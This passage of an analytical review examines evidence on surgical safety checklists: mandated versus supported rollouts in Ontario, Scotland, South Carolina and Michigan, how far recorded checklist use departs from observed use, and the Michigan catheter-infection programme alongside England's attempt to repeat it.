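Ramsay, Haynes and colleagues, in *Reducing Surgical Mortality in Scotland* (2019), describe a programme that provided far more help than Ontario guaranteed. Local nurses or doctors led the change and could adapt it to their specialty, and programme managers in every regional health board oversaw the work. Staff received training, and people from across the country met twice a year to share what was working. Throughout the programme, staff charted how often each operating theatre used the checklist and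 displayed the charts in every theatre suite, with the differences between theatres marked.

Ontario's ministry also collected compliance data, but it published hospital totals for outsiders to read. A total of 99% doesn't show a surgical team what to improve, whereas a Scottish team could see from the chart on the wall that the theatre next door was doing better.

Ramsay and colleagues analysed every admission to a Scottish acute hospital from 2000 to 2014, of which 6.8 million involved an operation. They used an interrupted time series to compare trends in the death rate before the checklist, during its rollout from 2008 to 2010, and afterwards. Before the checklist the rate was almost flat, falling by about 0.003 percentage points a year. It fell by 0.069 points a year during the rollout and by 0.019 points a year afterwards.

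In Scotland, 0.46% of surgical patients died in hospital in 2014. If the earlier trend had continued, 0.72% would have died, so the death rate was 37% lower than expected, with an interval from 18% to 55%. Scotland had roughly 450,000 surgical admissions a year, so this means nearly 1,200 fewer deaths than expected in 2014.

The Scottish results are also the best evidence so far on decay. If teams had begun merely reciting the list after the launch, and the list was what had reduced deaths, the death rate should have drifted back towards 0.72%. Instead, it stayed down for four years after use had become nearly universal. It fell further in those years, but that decline is too uncertain to distinguish from the old trend (P = 0.15).

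To test whether Scottish hospitals were getting safer in general, Ramsay and colleagues ran the same analysis on 5.8 million admissions without an operation and found no improvement (P = 0.42). A change specific to surgery, such as better anaesthesia, could still explain the result, but it would have had to begin in about 2008, after eight years of little change.

The rest of the safety programme is a more serious rival explanation, because all of it began in 2008. Ramsay and colleagues say that the checklist was the only one of the programme's ten essential measures that specifically targeted surgical patients. However, the press announcement in Medical Xpress (2019) describes the work as delivered "alongside a number of other surgical safety measures". The programme's surgical arm also aimed to prevent wound infections and blood clots more reliably. These efforts overlap with the checklist,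 but a hospital could make them without anyone reading a list aloud.

Ramsay and colleagues also had only summary data. They couldn't adjust fully for how ill people were because they lacked individual patients' records, and they couldn't check whether deaths fell most where teams used the checklist most because they lacked results for each hospital. The balance of emergency and planned admissions shifted during the 15 years, and a smaller share of emergencies would lower the death rate even if the checklist had no effect. The trends stayed similar after they adjusted for this shift. They did not assess how well teams carried out the checks.

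Several of the researchers had a stake in the result. Haynes and Gawande, who had led the pilot, were among the seven authors, and Medical Xpress reports that Gawande had advised the Scottish programme. Another author was the Scottish Government's national clinical director for healthcare quality. Their interests may have affected how readily the team credited the checklist for the fall in deaths, though they can't have altered the count.

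### Two voluntary programmes

In South Carolina, Ariadne Labs, the research centre that Gawande directed, invited every hospital to join a voluntary twelve-step programme. According to Harvard, hospitals customised the checklist, tested it on a small scale, and then observed and coached teams using it. Berry, Edmondson and colleagues (2017), who helped run the programme, write in *Structured implementation of surgical safety checklists* that each hospital formed a leadership team of clinicians and executives.

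Fourteen hospitals, which did nearly 40% of the state's inpatient surgery, completed the programme. Haynes and colleagues (2017) compared them with the other 44. Between 2010 and 2013, the 30-day death rate fell from 3.38% to 2.84% at the 14 hospitals and rose from 3.5% to 3.71% at the others (Mathias, 2017). These rates are far above Ontario's because the study covered only inpatients and included heart and brain surgery.

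Haynes and colleagues estimated the difference between the groups at 22%. Deaths at the 14 hospitals fell by 16%, and most of the remaining gap comes from a rise in deaths at the other hospitals. Whether to credit the programme with that part depends on why deaths rose. If patients across the state were getting sicker, the 14 hospitals avoided the trend, and 22% is the fair figure. If the rise was due to chance, the benefit was nearer 16%.

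In the 2019 debate, Urbach and Dimick point out that the state as a whole showed no effect. Mathias's figures support this. When the two groups are weighted by their share of surgery, the statewide death rate was about 3.45% in 2010 and 3.36% in 2013, a relative fall of roughly 3%.

Grouping hospitals by whether they finished the programme raises the same difficulty as the exclusions in the 2015 Norwegian trial. Completing the twelve steps takes organised managers and willing surgeons, and hospitals with both would probably have improved in other ways too. According to Cardiovascular Business, the comparison group consisted of hospitals that had not completed the programme by the end of 2013, so it would have included any that started and gave up. Becker's Hospital Review reports that death rates in the two groups had followed similar trends before the programme. The 14 hospitals were therefore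 not already improving faster, but this doesn't show how they would have done without it.

Surgical outcomes did not clearly improve at Michigan hospitals that combined a checklist with a programme to improve teamwork and safety culture. Hospitals there adopted the combination, called Keystone Surgery, between 2008 and 2010. *A Checklist-based Intervention to Improve Surgical Outcomes in Michigan* (Reames, Krell and colleagues, 2015) evaluated its effect on general surgery using data on 64,891 patients at 29 hospitals, 14 of which took part. Becker's Hospital Review's *Surgical checklists may not be effective at improving safety, study finds* reports that wound infections, complications and deaths within 30 days were all similar before and after adoption at those 14.

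One possible reason is that the Keystone tool was designed to raise compliance with recommended steps of care, so it would help little where compliance was already high. But South Carolina's advocates can't easily attribute the result to a lack of help, because Michigan's hospitals had a good deal of it. Dimick was one of Reames's co-authors, so each side of the later debate had produced some of the evidence it relied on.

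Smaller programmes also show that training does not guarantee fewer deaths. Tillman and colleagues (2013), cited in the review by de Jager and colleagues, studied 6,935 American patients whose surgical teams received training, monitoring and coaching. The death rate went from 0.9% to 1.0%. Wound infections after bowel surgery fell from 24.1% to 11.5%, but the overall infection rate barely changed. Sewell and colleagues (2011) studied a British orthopaedic department that used a training video and group teaching. Its death rate fell from 1.9% to 1.6%, but with 965 patients that difference could easily be due to chance.

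### The argument over Ontario

Leape argued against mandates in *The Checklist Conundrum* (2014), an editorial that accompanied the Ontario study. According to PSNet's summary, he holds that a checklist works only if hospitals adapt it to local conditions, train people in a new and consistent way of working, and involve the whole surgical team. He wanted federal money for local efforts instead of a mandate.

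Ontario's hospitals did little to adapt the checklist, which fits his account, but nearly all of them said they had run some kind of training, which fits it less well. Scotland's results don't fit the last part of his argument well either, because hospitals there got the training, local leadership and adaptation he recommends under a mandate. A ministry can evidently both require a checklist and support its use.

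In the 2019 debate, the two sides emphasized different rollouts. Urbach and Dimick say that studies of entire populations have found no effect on deaths, and that striking effects appear only when researchers restrict the analysis to select hospitals or patients. They cite Ontario and South Carolina. They don't mention Scotland, although the Scottish results had come out that April and cover every surgical admission in the country. Haynes and Gawande rely heavily on Scotland. They give the fall in deaths there as 39%, which matches the raw drop from 2000 to 2014. The estimated fall relative to the earlier trend is 37%.

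Urbach and Dimick are more persuasive on selection, the possibility that patients whose teams complete the checklist were already likely to do better. Haynes and Gawande point out that patients appear to do better the more closely teams follow the checklist. Urbach and Dimick counter with a Dutch hospital that van Klei and colleagues (2012) studied after it made the checklist mandatory. Teams there completed the full list in only 39% of operations. Compared with patients treated before the checklist was introduced, the odds of death were 77% lower for patients with a complete list, 16% higher for those with a partial one (which could be chance), and 57% higher for those with none.

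That last figure is a sign that teams skipped the checklist for the sickest patients, because going without it can't have made patients much more likely to die than they were before it existed. Urbach and Dimick add that hospital-wide deaths did not fall significantly. Measured this way, any link between the degree of checklist use and mortality reflects which patients get the checklist as much as the checklist's effect.

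Timing is the hardest point to settle. Haynes and Gawande object that Urbach and colleagues studied Ontario only three months after hospitals introduced the checklist. Urbach and colleagues had already replied that they used the same method as the studies that found large benefits, and they got similar results with longer and shorter intervals. The pilot's gains also appeared within months. The objection therefore holds only if a checklist takes longer to help in ordinary hospitals than it did in the closely supervised pilot.

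Scotland gives some reason to think so. The midpoints of Ontario's two periods are about nine months apart. At the pace of Scotland's rollout, 0.069 points a year, the death rate would fall by about 0.05 points in nine months, and Ontario's fell by 0.06. On this comparison, Ontario did no worse than Scotland over the same length of time. The difference is that Ramsay and colleagues tracked deaths in Scotland for several more years.

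The comparison is flawed because Scotland's hospitals adopted the checklist at different times. The national death rate would have declined gradually even if each hospital had improved all at once, so it can't show whether they improved suddenly or slowly. Urbach and colleagues aligned their data on each hospital's starting date, which is the better way to detect a sudden improvement, and found a small one at most. Longer-term trends for each Ontario hospital would do much to settle the question.

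### What a mandate adds

The table sets the rollouts side by side. The South Carolina figures for the whole state are the weighted estimates above.

| Rollout | Compulsory? | Help with adoption | Deaths | Comparison |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ontario | Yes | Left to each hospital | 0.71% → 0.65% | Same hospitals, about nine months earlier |
| Scotland | Yes | Training, local leaders, regular feedback | 0.46% in 2014 | 0.72% expected from the earlier trend |
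| South Carolina, 14 hospitals that finished | No | Twelve steps, with coaching | 3.38% → 2.84% | 3.5% → 3.71% at the other 44 |
| South Carolina, whole state | No | Offered to all | About 3.45% → 3.36% | None |
| Michigan, 14 hospitals | No | Teamwork and safety-culture programme | Similar before and after | Hospitals that did not take part |

Whether the checklist was mandatory doesn't distinguish the successes from the failures. Scotland and Ontario both required it, and Scotland had the best result of the four. If mandates turn checklists into box-ticking, something other than the checklist must explain Scotland's result. That is possible, given everything else the Scottish programme did, but there is no direct evidence for it.

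Support explains the differences somewhat better, since the clear falls all occurred where hospitals had a lot of it. However, Michigan's hospitals also had a lot of support and saw no clear fall. Length of follow-up explains the differences about as well as support does. The two clear falls appeared over three years or more, while Ontario's study covered only the first six months after each hospital started using the checklist. Scotland's rollout had the longest follow-up and looks best, but it should look worst if required checks usually decayed. Longer studies also give unrelated improvements more time to accumulate, so this pattern is suggestive at most.

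Mandates have one clear advantage, which is coverage. South Carolina offered its voluntary programme to every hospital, but 44 of the 58, which did about 60% of the surgery, did not complete it. A 22% reduction in deaths at hospitals that do 40% of the operations comes to about 9% across the state. Under Ontario's mandate, deaths fell by 8.5%, a result that its critics regard as a failure. Both figures are uncertain, because Ontario's could be due to chance and South Carolina's could reflect which hospitals completed the programme. But the voluntary programme and the mandate may have reduced deaths across the whole population by about the same proportion.

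Haynes and Gawande also cite England in arguing against mandates alone. They say an early requirement there, introduced without support, produced very high rates of documentation but only patchy clinically meaningful use. Supporting that claim requires comparing the paperwork with what teams do in the operating room, which neither Urbach and colleagues nor Ramsay and colleagues did.

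## What do surgical teams do when the record says the checklist was done?

Researchers who watch operations usually find that the team holds some version of the checklist pauses but leaves out much of the content. Pickering and colleagues (2013) watched 294 operations at five hospitals in the United Kingdom, where administrative audits showed checklist use in 95% of cases. They saw active participation in 73%, and the team communicated all the information on the list in only 55%. *Suboptimal compliance with surgical safety checklists in Colorado* (Biffl, Gallagher and colleagues, 2015) cites these results alongside its own from the United States.

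The British figures support Haynes and Gawande's complaint that England's early requirement led teams to document the checklist more than they used it. But more than half of the teams went through every item, so the checklist was more than a formality.

### Comparing the record with the operation

The gap is often wider than in the British study. In the United States, Levy and colleagues (2012) studied the checks before the first cut, which staff had documented as complete in 100% of cases. For most items, teams either skipped the check or did not do it as designed. Brown, Bermingham and colleagues (2021), in *Surgical safety checklist audits may be misleading!*, observed 3.5% compliance at their own hospital, where records showed 100%. The observed figure is probably so low because one missing item failed the whole list. Brown and colleagues were also starting a project to fix the problem,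 and hospitals with no problem have less reason to publish.

The most detailed comparison is *Does the Surgical Safety Checklist need a co-pilot?*, which covers 45 gynaecological operations at a Copenhagen hospital. A nurse there ticks off 28 items on a computer screen. Researchers scored each item from both the electronic record and video. Staff recorded a sign in and a time out for every operation, and the video confirmed that both always took place. But they recorded a sign out in 93% of operations and held one in 80%, so at least six recorded sign outs never happened. Staff recorded 89% of individual items as completed, compared with 47% on video.

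Part of that gap comes from the scoring rule, because the researchers counted an item only if someone said it aloud. If a nurse silently read the patient's wristband and then ticked the box, the check would not have counted. Speaking aloud is essential for a briefing item but matters less for a check that one person can make alone. But everyone in the room had agreed to be filmed, so teams may have been more careful than usual.

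| Study | What the record showed | What observers or video showed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pickering and colleagues, United Kingdom | Checklist used in 95% of operations | All information communicated in 55% |
| Levy and colleagues, United States | Checks before the first cut complete in 100% | Most items skipped or not done as designed |
| Brown and colleagues, one hospital | 100% compliance | 3.5% compliance |
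| *Does the Surgical Safety Checklist need a co-pilot?*, Denmark | 89% of items complete | 47% of items spoken aloud |

A newer Belgian study by Rennie and colleagues (2026) also found a gap between reported and observed use. The researchers reviewed recordings of the time out in 212 endovascular procedures, which surgeons perform inside blood vessels. *Mining the Gap*, a commentary on the study by Turley and Brindle (2026), reports that teams completed fewer items with an electronic list than with a paper one. However, raters saw no significant difference in how well the teams communicated or how engaged they were, so the number of items completed is an imperfect guide to attention. Turley helped develop the rating tool, so the commentary's praise for it is not independent.

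Documented compliance also depends on what hospitals count. Fridrich, Imhof and Schwappach (2022), in *Compliance with the surgical safety checklist in Switzerland*, collected records of 8,622 operations from 12 hospitals that had volunteered. On average, staff had applied each section of the checklist in 91% of operations, but a section counted as applied if even one item was ticked. The average fell to 81% when the researchers left out sections that hospitals had marked as partly applied.

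### Which items teams leave out

Biffl and colleagues did the largest of these observational studies, covering 854 operations at ten Colorado hospitals in 2012 and 2013. Over 90% of hospitals answering a statewide survey had said they used the checklist. The observers, mostly operating-room staff not involved in the procedure, recorded each item without telling the team.

Teams confirmed the patient and the procedure in at least 95% of operations, and the site in 91% of those where it was relevant. They discussed the anaesthetist's concerns in 39%, the expected blood loss in 19% and the length of the operation in 16%. Team members introduced themselves in 30%. Teams did even worse on the checks before anaesthesia, which three hospitals completed in 5% of operations or fewer.

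Teams thus neglected the items through which the checklist is supposed to improve communication. They were careful to confirm the patient's identity and the surgical site, but operations on the wrong patient or body part are too rare to have much effect on a hospital's death rate. Some omissions were reasonable. Biffl and colleagues suggest that surgeons may see little point in reviewing the critical steps of a routine hernia repair, or in introducing people who work together every day.

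The items that teams do carefully are also the ones that American regulators press hardest. The 2024 safety goals of the Joint Commission, the country's main hospital accreditor, include checking for the correct patient and correct site and pausing before surgery. This fits poorly with the theory that requiring a check turns it into a formality. But these are also short factual questions that a nurse can ask the room without waiting for the surgeon to start a discussion.

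In Colorado, teams skipped items more often than they recited them mindlessly. Observers reported that doctors took an active part in 71% of cases, most of the team paid no attention in 9%, and the team was "just going through the motions" in 4%. Attention is hard to judge from across a room, so the last two figures are less reliable than the counts of spoken items.

Some hospitals do much better. *Adherence to the WHO surgical safety checklist* (Schwendimann, Blatter and colleagues, 2019) reports on 72 time outs observed at University Hospital Basel about three years after the hospital introduced its checklist. Teams completed each clinical item in 96% to 100% of them, though staff could see the observers, which may have raised compliance. *Prospective Investigation of the Operating Room Time-Out Process* also reports high compliance, at a hospital where most time outs took less than a minute.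 At least one person was actively distracted in 10.2% of them, but teams stopped ten because of a safety concern, so the time out could still halt an operation there.

### Does use fade over time?

Most of these studies observed teams during a single period, so they can't show whether the checks used to be better. Rennie and colleagues suspect that habitual use may have degraded into ticking boxes to satisfy administrators, but they had only one set of recordings.

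The clearest record of decline comes from the plastic surgery department of Yekatit 12 Hospital in Addis Ababa. *Implementation of the WHO Surgical Safety Checklist in an Ethiopian Referral Hospital* (Bashford, Reshamwalla and colleagues, 2014) describes a well-supported introduction. Staff spent five months agreeing on a local version, then had a day of teaching, simulation and role play. Volunteer clinicians helped them in the operating theatre for the first two weeks. A month after the launch, all 16 staff who returned a questionnaire said the checklist improved patient safety.

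The researchers compared the completed forms with the logbook of operations under general anaesthetic and found forms for 89% of operations in May 2012, 62% in June, 56% in July, 53% in August, 24% in September, 42% in October and 18% in November. The share fell even though a local surgeon was leading the project and volunteers were still at the hospital.

The true fall was probably smaller, because the monthly figures leave out 46 undated forms, about a quarter of all those found. If those forms were spread evenly across the operations that appear to have none, checklist use would be about 92% in May and about 44% in November. If all 46 came from the last three months, use in that period would be 71%, not far below the 76% for May and June together. Staff also said that some forms had ended up in patients' notes, and that the logbook included short cases for which they had agreed not to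 use the checklist.

Even if the fall was as steep as it looks, it was not box-ticking, because staff stopped filling in the forms and the record showed the drop. In a department that had to report 98% compliance to a ministry, staff might have kept filling them in while their checks declined in the same way, and the published figure would have stayed flat.

Checklist use can also improve over time. In *How does the WHO Surgical Safety Checklist fit with existing perioperative risk* (2020), Wæhle, Haugen and colleagues returned in 2016 to two surgical units that had taken part in the Norwegian trial of 2009 and 2010. An operating theatre nurse complained that colleagues still did not stop and concentrate during the checklist, but said that things had improved since the beginning. A nurse anaesthetist said the checklist was used better and more often because doctors had become more involved.

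### How a check becomes empty

Wæhle and colleagues spent 40 hours observing 12 planned operations and interviewed 17 staff. The interviews show why staff who want to keep patients safe may still rush or skip a safety check.

One reason is that the checklist repeats questions. The anaesthetic staff had already assessed the patient and tested their equipment, so the sign in seemed to add nothing. One nurse anaesthetist found it embarrassing to ask patients the same things twice, and had almost stopped asking about allergies because the anaesthetist would do so on arrival. If the anaesthetist also comes to rely on the nurse, nobody asks the patient about allergies. Wæhle and colleagues also argue that the anaesthetic staff were thinking mainly about their own tasks, and that a check that tells them nothing new may still inform the rest of the team.

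Another reason is that the right people are not in the room. In Basel, observers saw a correct sign out in only 7 of 32 operations. In the others, the surgeon or the nurses had left, or the anaesthetist was busy elsewhere. The same observers saw nearly perfect time outs, so being watched was not enough to make teams do the sign out.

Part of the difficulty is a timing conflict that more training would not remove. Russ and colleagues (2015), as summarised by Schwendimann and colleagues, found that teams struggled to choose when to do the sign out. If they waited until the wound was closed, the surgeon had often left, but if they did it earlier, the nurses had often not finished the final count.

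Staff sometimes record the checklist as complete before it is finished. At one of the Norwegian hospitals, a single electronic box covered the whole checklist, and staff ticked it after the sign in or the time out, before the sign out was due. The other hospital had lower recorded compliance, but it required three separate ticks, so its teams were not necessarily less thorough.

In Addis Ababa, staff who did the sign out rarely left the sponge count blank on the form, but they told the researchers that they did not usually count. Except in a few procedures where the team counted properly, the surgeon looked into the wound and reported that it was clear. Staff considered this visual check sufficient for shallow plastic surgery, and they may have been right, but anyone reading the form would think that someone had counted the sponges.

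Fear of blame also affects what staff record. Staff at the same hospital insisted that the form have no space for a signature, because they might be held responsible if something went wrong. They were also reluctant to confirm the procedure before the operation, since the surgeon might perform a different one and the paperwork would not match.

Junior staff may notice that a check is inadequate but lack the authority to stop the operation. One of the Norwegian nurses described surgeons who mumbled through the list as they entered the room and declared it complete, and said it takes some years of experience to make them repeat it. A nurse anaesthetist who got no response after a second attempt would "just let it go and tick off the box". WHO's design gives the coordinator the power to hold up the team, but the coordinator has to be willing to use it against a senior colleague. Rennie and colleagues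 found that surgeons with more procedural experience were less likely to complete the checklist, so the surgeons who most need to be challenged may also be the hardest for junior staff to confront.

Wæhle and colleagues cite the case of a patient at one of the Norwegian hospitals who had the wrong surgery even though the team used the checklist. An analysis found that the team had noticed departures from the plan during the checks but had not responded to them.

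Hospitals and their overseers measure compliance by counting forms. Norway's indicator was the share of operations with a checklist, which both the hospitals and the regional health authority monitored. Wæhle and colleagues warn that managers who simply demand high rates encourage workarounds and turn the checklist into a tick-box exercise. Turley and Brindle point out that the person reporting compliance usually belongs to the team being measured and may be under pressure to report a good result. Ontario's hospitals, which reported at least 98% compliance, had the same incentive.

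This is plausible, but none of these studies compared similar hospitals with and without a target. Teams also skipped many items in Colorado, where hospitals had adopted the checklist without a mandate like Ontario's. The duplicated questions and absent surgeons explain why teams skipped checks, and a target gives staff a reason to tick the box anyway.

The Norwegian teams could concentrate when they saw a reason to. Wæhle and colleagues noticed that the room fell silent when anaesthesia began, minutes after the same people had kept talking and working during the sign-in.

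A quick check may still be a meaningful one. *The surgical time-out* (Zagarese, Hernandez and colleagues, 2025) analysed 58 heart surgery teams, whose time outs lasted between 14 and 127 seconds. Teams that rated the time out as more useful spent longer on it, and their nurses left the room less often to fetch missing instruments. But after adjustment for the surgeon and the hospital, the length of the time out was almost unrelated to those trips. Staff gave their ratings after surgery, so a smooth operation may have improved their opinion of the time out.

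### Do patients with a complete checklist die less often?

If careless use weakens the checklist, patients whose teams complete it should do better, and that seems to have happened at the Dutch hospital studied by van Klei and colleagues (2012). Compared with earlier patients, the odds ratio for death was 0.44 with a complete list (confidence interval 0.28 to 0.70), 1.09 with a partial one and 1.16 with none. The figures quoted in the 2019 debate are more extreme but follow the same pattern. However, teams completed the list less often in urgent cases and for patients at higher risk of dying, as Biffl and colleagues note, and deaths among those patients did not fall.

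A hypothetical set of 10,000 operations shows how large this bias can be. The checklist has no effect, so 0.5% of planned patients and 5% of emergency patients die whether or not the team completes it. Teams complete it in 90% of planned operations and 50% of emergencies.

| Type of operation | Complete list: patients | Complete list: deaths | Not complete: patients | Not complete: deaths |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
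| Planned | 7,200 | 36 | 800 | 4 |
| Emergency | 1,000 | 50 | 1,000 | 50 |
| All | 8,200 | 86 (1.0%) | 1,800 | 54 (3.0%) |

The useless checklist appears to cut the odds of death by about two thirds (odds ratio 0.34). Researchers can adjust for emergencies if they recorded them, but patients also differ in how ill they are in ways that hospital data don't capture.

Real teams behave somewhat like the invented ones. In the Swiss data, emergencies made up 18% of the operations in which staff applied all three sections and 45% of those in which they applied none. The sign out adds another bias, since a team can't hold a normal one for a patient who dies on the operating table, and the death then causes the incomplete checklist.

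*The surgical safety checklist and patient outcomes after surgery* (Abbott, Ahmad and colleagues, 2018) avoided part of this problem by including only planned surgery. It covered one week of inpatient operations in each of 27 countries, with 44,814 patients at 497 hospitals. Teams used a checklist for 90% of the patients. The hospital death rate was 0.4% with a checklist and 1.0% without. After adjustment for age, illness and type of surgery, the odds ratio for death was 0.49 (confidence interval 0.32 to 0.77).

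However, complications were about as common with the checklist as without it (odds ratio 1.02, interval 0.88 to 1.19). If the checklist saved lives by getting antibiotics in on time, it should also have reduced complications by preventing infections. It might instead help teams rescue patients once a complication has occurred. Abbott and colleagues offer another explanation, that hospitals where the checklist is routine may simply provide better care.

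The pattern across countries fits that explanation. Compared with the study average, the odds of death were 80% higher in the countries that used the checklist least and 39% lower in those that used it most. The model for deaths allowed for differences between hospitals but not separately for differences between countries, because the version that included countries failed to produce a result. The study recorded only whether a team used the checklist, so it can't show whether careful use works better than careless use.

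In England, checklist use is so common that it is hard to compare deaths with and without one. Mayer and colleagues (2016) studied 6,714 patients, and according to Abbott and colleagues' review, all but 220 had a checklist. At a death rate of 1.5%, about three of those 220 would die, too few for a useful comparison. Researchers therefore have to compare complete checklists with partial ones, and the sickest patients may be more likely to get the partial ones.

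### A weak checklist or weak use?

Observation shows that recorded use overstates real use, but not how much benefit is lost as a result. If the checklist helps only when teams do it properly, its overall effect is:

reduction in deaths overall = share of operations with a proper checklist × reduction in those operations

Suppose a checklist cuts deaths by 40% when teams do it properly, and they do it properly in one operation in five. Deaths then fall by 0.2 × 40% = 8%, the same as with a checklist that cuts deaths by only 8% but that every team does properly.

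Ontario's results can't distinguish between a large benefit limited to patients who had a proper checklist and a small benefit for everyone. At the earlier death rate, 71 of every 10,000 patients would die. If 2,000 of the 10,000 patients had a proper checklist, and it cut deaths in that group from 14.2 to about 8.5, total deaths would fall to about 65. An 8% reduction across all 10,000 patients would also give about 65. Ontario's death rate after the checklist was 0.65%, or 65 per 10,000, a fall of 8.5%.

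The uncertainty in Ontario's figure allows an even wider range of effects. The favourable end of its confidence interval is a fall in deaths of about 20%, which would result if a proper checklist cut deaths by 40% and half of the operations had one. The interval also includes no benefit. If Ontario's teams were about as thorough as the British teams Pickering and colleagues watched, at 55%, a fall of 8.5% implies that a proper checklist cuts deaths by roughly 15%.

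The formula leaves out any good a partial checklist may do, for instance if the team remembers the antibiotic but skips the briefing. It also assumes that proper checks are spread evenly, whereas teams tend to skip them for the patients most likely to die. In the made-up example, 82% of patients had a complete list, but they accounted for only 61% of the deaths. If completing the checklist cut deaths by 40%, it would prevent about 25% of deaths overall, not the 33% that the formula predicts.

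Whether a hospital should coach its teams more depends on how well the checklist works and how well they already do it. If the checklist is effective but teams rarely do it properly, doing it properly every time would lower Ontario's deaths from about 65 to 43 in every 10,000 operations. If it has little effect and teams already do it well, more coaching would achieve nothing. To find out which is the case, researchers would have to improve the quality of the checks at some hospitals but not others, and then compare death rates.

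## What do the trials of intensive-care and childbirth checklists add?

Researchers have tested two other medical checklists, one in Indian childbirth facilities and one in Brazilian intensive care units. They randomly chose which sites would get a checklist and help using it, then recorded what staff did and what happened to patients.

Measuring both helps to distinguish two kinds of failure. In empty performance, staff complete the form but care for patients just as they did before. With an ineffective target, staff do carry out more of the steps, but those steps aren't what limits patients' survival. For example, if a checklist prompts midwives to measure every woman's blood pressure, the performance is empty when they write down a figure without using the cuff. The target is ineffective if they measure it carefully but nobody treats the women with dangerous readings.

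An earlier programme in Michigan seems to have avoided both failures, and it is the best-known checklist success outside surgery.

### Michigan's campaign against catheter infections

A central venous catheter is a thin tube that a doctor inserts into a large vein to give drugs and fluids, and bacteria can enter the blood through it. In *An Intervention to Decrease Catheter-Related Bloodstream Infections in the ICU*, Pronovost, Needham and colleagues (2006) reported an estimated 80,000 such infections and up to 28,000 deaths a year in American intensive care. Their programme promoted five practices: washing hands, using full sterile barriers during insertion, cleaning the skin with the disinfectant chlorhexidine, avoiding the vein in the groin where possible, and removing catheters that patients no longer need.

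The study covered 103 intensive care units, nearly all in Michigan. Within 18 months, the mean infection rate fell from 7.7 to 1.4 per 1,000 catheter-days (a catheter-day is one patient with a catheter for one day). After adjustment for hospital size and teaching status, the fall was 66% (confidence interval 50% to 77%). The median unit's rate fell from 2.7 to zero, which is less remarkable than it sounds because a typical unit had about 500 catheter-days in three months. At a rate of 1.4, about half of such units would report no infections in any given quarter.

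The checklist covering the five practices was one part of a large package:

- Each unit named at least one doctor and one nurse as team leaders. The researchers trained them through conference calls every other week, coaching, and statewide meetings twice a year.
- The team leaders taught their colleagues how to prevent infections, with help from the hospital's infection-control staff.
- Each unit set up a cart with all the supplies for inserting a catheter.
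- A nurse watched each insertion and had the authority to stop the doctor, except in an emergency, if the doctor skipped a step.
- Staff discussed on daily rounds whether to remove each catheter.
- Teams received their number of infections every month and their infection rate every quarter.
- The researchers asked every hospital's chief executive to stock chlorhexidine. Six weeks later, 56 of the 67 hospitals did.
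- The units also introduced a daily goals sheet, a programme to improve safety culture, and measures against pneumonia in patients on ventilators.

Pronovost and colleagues did not test the parts of their program separately, so changes such as stocking the right disinfectant may account for much of the result. They also lacked the resources to observe catheter insertions, so nobody knows how faithfully staff followed the five practices.

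The study had no comparison group, and 48 of the 103 units supplied no infection data from before the programme. The missing data probably do not explain the fall in infections, because the fall was even larger (85%) in the 53 units that reported continuously from the start.

Infections also kept falling, though they should have risen again if the checklist had decayed into box-ticking. The adjusted rate was 38% below its starting point in the first three months and declined in every later quarter. A summary on AHRQ PSNet describes a continued decline from 2005 to 2013, which the researchers credit to robust training in managing change and to ongoing support.

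### How nurses got the power to stop a doctor

Dixon-Woods, Bosk and colleagues (2011), in *Explaining Michigan*, reject the popular view that a simple checklist explains the Michigan programme's success. They developed their theory after the event, without fieldwork, and two of the five authors had led the programme. But their account includes details that the original study leaves out.

Forty units signed up at first. Others asked to join as word spread, until the programme covered 85% of the state's intensive care beds. Units wrote their own checklists but had to keep the main practices. Up to 500 people attended the workshops, where they heard about Josie King, an 18-month-old who died after a series of hospital errors that began with a catheter infection. Many intensive care staff had regarded these infections as a normal part of the work. Stories like hers, and figures showing that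 some units had far fewer infections than others, helped convince staff that most were preventable.

Doctors resisted the rule about stopping them because they feared looking stupid in front of colleagues, and nurses resisted it because they did not want to have their "heads bitten off". The programme leaders encouraged senior doctors to ask nurses to challenge them, and invited nurses to phone the leaders if a doctor insisted on going ahead. No nurse ever did, but several reported that threatening to call was enough. WHO's surgical checklist gives its coordinator similar authority on paper, but the Norwegian nurse anaesthetist who gave up and ticked the box had nobody to call for support.

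Joining was voluntary, but the leaders also pressed units to comply once they had joined. If a unit failed to send in its data, they contacted the chief executive, and if the data still did not come, they asked the unit to leave, though none did. Dixon-Woods and colleagues call such tactics "hard edges".

Unlike Ontario's hospitals, which reported completed checklists, Michigan's units reported infections, and falsely ticking a checklist does not lower an infection count. Units could still have under-reported infections, but the programme asked infection-control staff from outside the unit to count them, and it shared the results only among participants, without naming units.

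### Matching Michigan: the same steps in England

England's National Patient Safety Agency tried to repeat this success between 2009 and 2011 in a programme called Matching Michigan. *'Matching Michigan'* (Bion, Richardson and colleagues, 2013) reports data from 215 of the country's 223 intensive care units. In adult units, the mean infection rate was 3.7 per 1,000 catheter-days in the first group to join. Twenty months later, the rate across all groups was 1.48, which was 60% lower and almost equal to Michigan's final rate.

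But the programme probably caused little of the fall. Units joined in four groups, though not in random order, and infections did not fall any faster after the training. Infections caught before patients reached intensive care, which the programme did not target, fell in parallel. Dixon-Woods, Leslie and colleagues (2013) add in *Explaining Matching Michigan* that units still waiting to join improved as quickly as those already taking part. Each new group started with about the infection rate the previous group had reached. But the waiting units had already been exposed to much of the same advice, so the programme may have done more than these figures suggest.

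A simple before-and-after study would have credited the programme with the whole 60%. That is reason to doubt that Michigan's programme caused all of its 66% fall. There is separate evidence that the approach works, however. According to Dixon-Woods and colleagues (2013), Marsteller and colleagues (2012) randomised other American hospitals to the Michigan programme and found that it outperformed the background trend.

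Dixon-Woods and colleagues (2013) spent about 910 hours observing 19 English units, 17 of them in the programme, and interviewed 98 staff. Bion, a co-author, had been the programme's senior clinical lead. Staff in one of the 17 units thought the programme had transformed their care, those in five thought it had boosted existing efforts, and those in the other 11 credited it with little or nothing.

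The two programmes promoted almost the same practices but differed in how they were run:

| | Michigan | Matching Michigan |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Led by | A university and the state hospital association | A government agency |
| Contact between units | Weekly calls at first, then regular calls and workshops every six months | Two training events for each group; calls dropped after poor attendance |
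| The five practices | New to the units as a checklist | Mostly government policy since 2007 |
| Who counted infections | Infection-control staff from outside the unit | Each unit decided |
| Mean infection rate at the start | 7.7 | 3.7 |

English staff had already had years of infection targets, which many regarded as harsh. One consultant said that Matching Michigan "was dumped on top of us from above". In one unit, somebody crossed out the title on the programme's file and wrote "Exceeding Michigan". A senior nurse said hospital executives emailed to ask why the unit had not submitted its data: "So you go back to just tick boxing." She added that staff had lost interest in how catheters were inserted. Her account is direct testimony that outside pressure for figures can produce box-ticking, though it comes from one person.

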